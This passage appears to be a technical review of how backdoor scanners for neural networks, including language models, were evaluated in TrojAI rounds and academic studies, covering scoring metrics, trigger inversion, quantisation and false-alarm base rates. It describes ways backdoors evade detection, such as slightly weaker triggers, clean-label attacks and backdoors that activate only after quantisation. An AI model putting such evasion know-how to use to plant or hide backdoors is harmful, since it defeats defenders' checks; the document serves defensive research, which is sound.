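For each model, a TrojAI scanner returned a probability p that the model had a backdoor. The programme first ranked scanners by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p) for backdoored models and −ln(1 − p) for clean ones. Lower scores are better, and a scanner that always returns 0.5 scores 0.69. Giving a clean model a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, and giving it 0.999 adds 6.9, so one confident mistake can make an otherwise good score much worse. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid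 this penalty. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the scanner ranks the models.

Cross-entropy and ROC-AUC can rank submissions differently. In the round on detectors of malicious PDF files, the submission with the best cross-entropy, 0.147, used only two probabilities, 0 and 0.92, and had a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another submission had the best ROC-AUC, 0.992, but a cross-entropy of 0.244.

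A buyer can't tell from either measure how often a scanner raises a false alarm. If half of that round's 120 test models had backdoors, the first submission's figures are consistent with a scanner that gave a score of 0.92 to all 60 backdoored models and to five of the 60 clean ones. A scanner that missed five backdoored models and flagged no clean ones would have the same ROC-AUC of 0.958. The first scanner's false-alarm rate of 8% would matter a lot to someone who scans thousands of models.

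### The results for trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues list 30 results for trigger inversion from 17 rounds. They come from three groups, led by Purdue University, Indiana University Bloomington and the research institute SRI. Grouped by task, the results are:

| Task | Rounds | Best ROC-AUC in each round | Lowest ROC-AUC of any team | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.61 | 0.30–6.19 |
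| Language tasks with smaller models | 5 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.75 | 0.26–0.79 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.93 | 0.17–0.28 |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06–0.11 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 0.71–0.99 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.65 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28–0.32 |

The best scanner in a round usually ranked models well, but scanners in the same round could differ widely. On the February 2021 image classifiers, SRI's scanner had a ROC-AUC of 0.93 and Indiana's had 0.61. In an earlier image round, Indiana's cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times that of a scanner that always outputs a probability of 0.5.

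Trigger inversion met the programme's performance standard in more than half of all rounds, which supports the judgement that it was arguably the most successful approach. However, the perfect scores probably had little to do with trigger inversion in the strict sense. For the reinforcement-learning agents, SRI measured how strongly small changes in an agent's observations affected its decisions. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explicitly invert a trigger. For large language models, SRI searched for unusually well memorised text, and Purdue used BAIT, which reconstructs the attacker's sentence instead of the trigger.

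The test set for those language models also contained only 12 models. If six had backdoors and a scanner caught all six, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 60%.

The programme's datasets cover 25 detection rounds, but the table has inversion results for only 17. Of the other eight, four were on cybersecurity, two on reinforcement learning and two on language models. A missing result could mean that inversion failed or that no team tried it. Either way, the 17 rounds are not a random sample of the tasks a defender might face.

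Reese and colleagues also describe limits that fit the failures seen in other tests. Inversion assumes that the trigger is consistent and small in the feature space, and it requires a lot of computation and careful tuning. It can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class, or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. The teams also had to do considerable work to adapt a method to a new kind of model.

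### Scanners that fit the test too well

A scanner can do well in one round because it suits that round's models. To measure this, the programme's evaluators ran the scanners from the second, third and fourth rounds, all on image classification, on the models from the other two rounds. The ARM-UCSD team's third-round scanners did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the second and fourth. The team that included Purdue improved over time, and some of its fourth-round scanners also did well on the second round's models and reasonably well on the third's.

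The evaluators also compared each scanner's results on the training, test and holdout models. Three early fourth-round submissions from the Purdue team did very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the others, and was its first to meet the round's target. The test results were not much better than the holdout results, so the teams had apparently not used their repeated submissions to tune their scanners to the test models.

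A scanner that reconstructs triggers can still depend on the models used to train it. SRI's TopoTrigger reconstructs several candidate triggers, measures properties such as their shape and colour, and passes these measurements to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. A buyer with only one unfamiliar model has no such training set and should not expect the published accuracy.

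A scanner's settings can also change its verdicts. The evaluators tested this on an object-detection scanner from the research institute ICSI, which analysed weights instead of inverting triggers and had a ROC-AUC of 0.987. They retrained the scanner with 128 different learning rates and ran each version on 119 models. About 10% of the 15,232 verdicts were wrong. The learning rates that led to wrong verdicts largely overlapped with those that led to correct ones, so no range was obviously safe. Trigger inversion has similar problems. For example, UNICORN flagged every model when run with its default settings.

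### Backdoors that work only some of the time

TrojAI's minimum success rates excluded weak backdoors, but these can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. A trigger that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. It may also need fewer poisoned examples and leave weaker traces. The evaluators therefore ran a separate test, applying scanners built for stronger backdoors to models that NIST had trained for two language rounds but excluded. These models still had to perform well on clean inputs, but their triggers no longer had to meet a minimum success rate.

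How visible a backdoor is depends on how it was planted as well as on its success rate. In another TrojAI experiment, researchers who already knew the triggers trained simple classifiers to recognise from a language model's activations when its backdoor was active. Across all the backdoors, a higher success rate went with better detection, with a correlation of about 0.8, but most of this correlation came from how the testers had planted the backdoors. The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's sentence came directly after the trigger in the training text, and 0.865 when it came at a random later point. With random placement, a higher success rate no longer went with better detection.

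A backdoor can evade Neural Cleanse if its trigger works slightly less often than the 99% success rate the scanner requires, as happened with a handcrafted backdoor that worked on 93% of images. A detection rate measured only on near-perfect triggers is therefore weak evidence of how well a scanner detects less reliable ones.

### Tests on harder data

Academic tests have their own gaps. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a different paper from the one on alternative triggers, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences. The counts cover defences of every kind:

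- About 73% tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on the full ImageNet collection with 1,000 classes.
- About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.
- About 5% reported how long the defence takes.
- Nine of the 183 papers measured how stealthy the attacks were.

Abad and colleagues also write that researchers almost never test defences against adaptive attackers, which contradicts their own figure of 58%. But considering such an attacker can mean anything from running a brief experiment to seriously trying to defeat the defence.

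They then re-tested 15 defences (16 according to the abstract) in more than 3,000 experiments. The experiments covered digits, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, four network types, and five attacks, including WaNet and a clean-label attack called Narcissus. The attacks poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data.

The drop in performance varied greatly between defences. On digits, NAD (a repair method) and PDB (a defence applied during training) reduced the attack success rate to about 10–18% and kept accuracy at 92–99%. On ImageNet, NAD severely damaged accuracy and PDB did not finish in time. Only Metasift still worked well there, with an attack success rate of at most 1% and accuracy of roughly 66–80%. But Metasift works on the training data before training starts, so it cannot help the buyer of a finished model.

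The effectiveness of some methods depended heavily on the type of network. On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace reduced the attack success rate to about 7% for DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

Abad and colleagues tested the detectors Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN on ten poisoned models. The detectors found the BadNets and AdvDoor attacks in several types of network, but they missed Narcissus in the networks where its backdoor worked. The published description mentions no clean models in this test, so it gives no false alarm rate.

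All of these tests used the defences' default settings. Abad and colleagues consider this the only fair choice but acknowledge that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. A defender who can't tune a scanner on known models would probably also have to rely on default settings. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate after the defence was applied varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a good result from a single run is weak evidence that a defence works.

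### Models in compressed form

Researchers usually test scanners on models that store each weight as a 32-bit number. Before putting a model into use, companies often reduce this to 8 or 4 bits to save memory and time, which is called quantisation. In its simplest form, a weight w becomes

s × round(w / s), where s = largest weight / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Here b is the number of bits, and the largest weight is measured by absolute value. If that value is 0.7, a weight of 0.234 becomes about 0.231 with 8 bits and 0.2 with 4 bits.

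Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested how this affects five defences. They used one type of network and trained one backdoored model each for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The trigger was a white square of 3 by 3 pixels. Only Neural Cleanse detected anything:

| Model | Precision | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | detected |
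| CIFAR-10 | 8 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | missed |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 52.7% | 91.0% | missed |
| Traffic signs | 32 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | detected |
| Traffic signs | 8 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | missed |
| Traffic signs | 4 bits | 95.6% | 99.3% | detected |

Pandey and Ye correctly report that all five defences had a detection rate of zero after 8-bit quantisation, but four of them had already failed on the 32-bit models. The overall detection rate fell from 20% to 0% because Neural Cleanse went from two detections to none.

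The trigger sizes suggest a technical cause. In the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model, the target class had a trigger of size 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. In the 8-bit model, every class had a trigger of exactly 27.9. Pandey and Ye argue that quantisation distorts the loss surface, so all the searches end at the same poor solution. It seems more likely that the searches received no gradient from the classifier, so the penalty on trigger size shrank every class's mask in the same way. The PyTorch function Pandey and Ye used for 8-bit quantisation produces models that can classify inputs but do not support the backward pass that trigger inversion needs.

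This would also explain why Neural Cleanse succeeded on the 4-bit traffic-sign model, although 4 bits are much coarser than 8. Pandey and Ye rounded that model's weights but did the calculations in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so gradients were available. The 4-bit CIFAR-10 model had lost too much accuracy to be useful. If this explanation is right, a defender can convert the 8-bit weights back to 32-bit numbers and scan that copy, though the study did not try this.

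Pandey and Ye recommend scanning before quantisation. This is sensible, but other researchers have built backdoors that become active only after quantisation, and a scan of the original model would miss them. A defender who has both versions should scan the original and a 32-bit copy of the quantised model.

### How often a flagged model has a backdoor

The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor depends partly on how common backdoors are, so a defender cannot infer it from the detection rate alone, even if that rate is accurate.

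Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones, and that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean models, which is 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, about 1.8%, have a backdoor.

The same scanner looks much better in a benchmark where half of the models have backdoors:

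| Share of models with a backdoor | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |

Even at the lowest rate, a flag makes a backdoor about 18 times as likely as before. That justifies examining the candidate trigger more closely, but it is weak grounds for accusing the supplier. Running the same scan again adds little evidence, because a natural trigger that caused the first false alarm will probably cause another.

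Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored, and one in 1,000 is only an illustration. The share is probably higher among models from an unknown supplier with a motive to attack the buyer than among models from an established developer.

When backdoors are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few backdoors. If the scanner caught every backdoored model but still flagged 5% of clean ones, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. If it still caught 90% but flagged only 0.1% of clean models, the share would be 47%. Most tests are too small to demonstrate a false alarm rate that low. A scanner that flags none of 20 clean models could have a false alarm rate of almost 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to scan about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

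### What a scan report should state

Abad and colleagues recommend that papers on defences publish their code, report running times, include clean models and adaptive attackers, and give the spread over repeated runs. The report on a single scanned model needs similar information:

- The exact file scanned, its numerical precision, and any conversion before the scan.
- The number and source of the clean inputs, and whether the scanner tested its candidates on inputs that the search had not used.
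- The classes or pairs of classes searched, the forms of trigger covered, and any searches that the scanner skipped or stopped early.
- The settings and how the defender chose them, the number of starting points, and the running time.
- The size and success rate of every candidate, along with the threshold, so that a reader can see how close the verdict was.
- The detection and false alarm rates of the same scanner at the same settings, with the number and type of models behind each figure.
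- The attacks in that test, including any designed to evade the scanner.

For example, a report on a traffic-sign model could state that the scan covered small fixed patches in all 43 classes of the 32-bit model, but not pairs of classes, and used 500 clean photographs and five starting points per class. It could also state that the smallest candidate had an anomaly index of 1.4, and that with the same settings the scanner caught 184 of 200 models with planted patches and flagged 9 of 200 clean ones. If nobody had tested the scanner on warps, filters or adaptive attacks, the report should say so.
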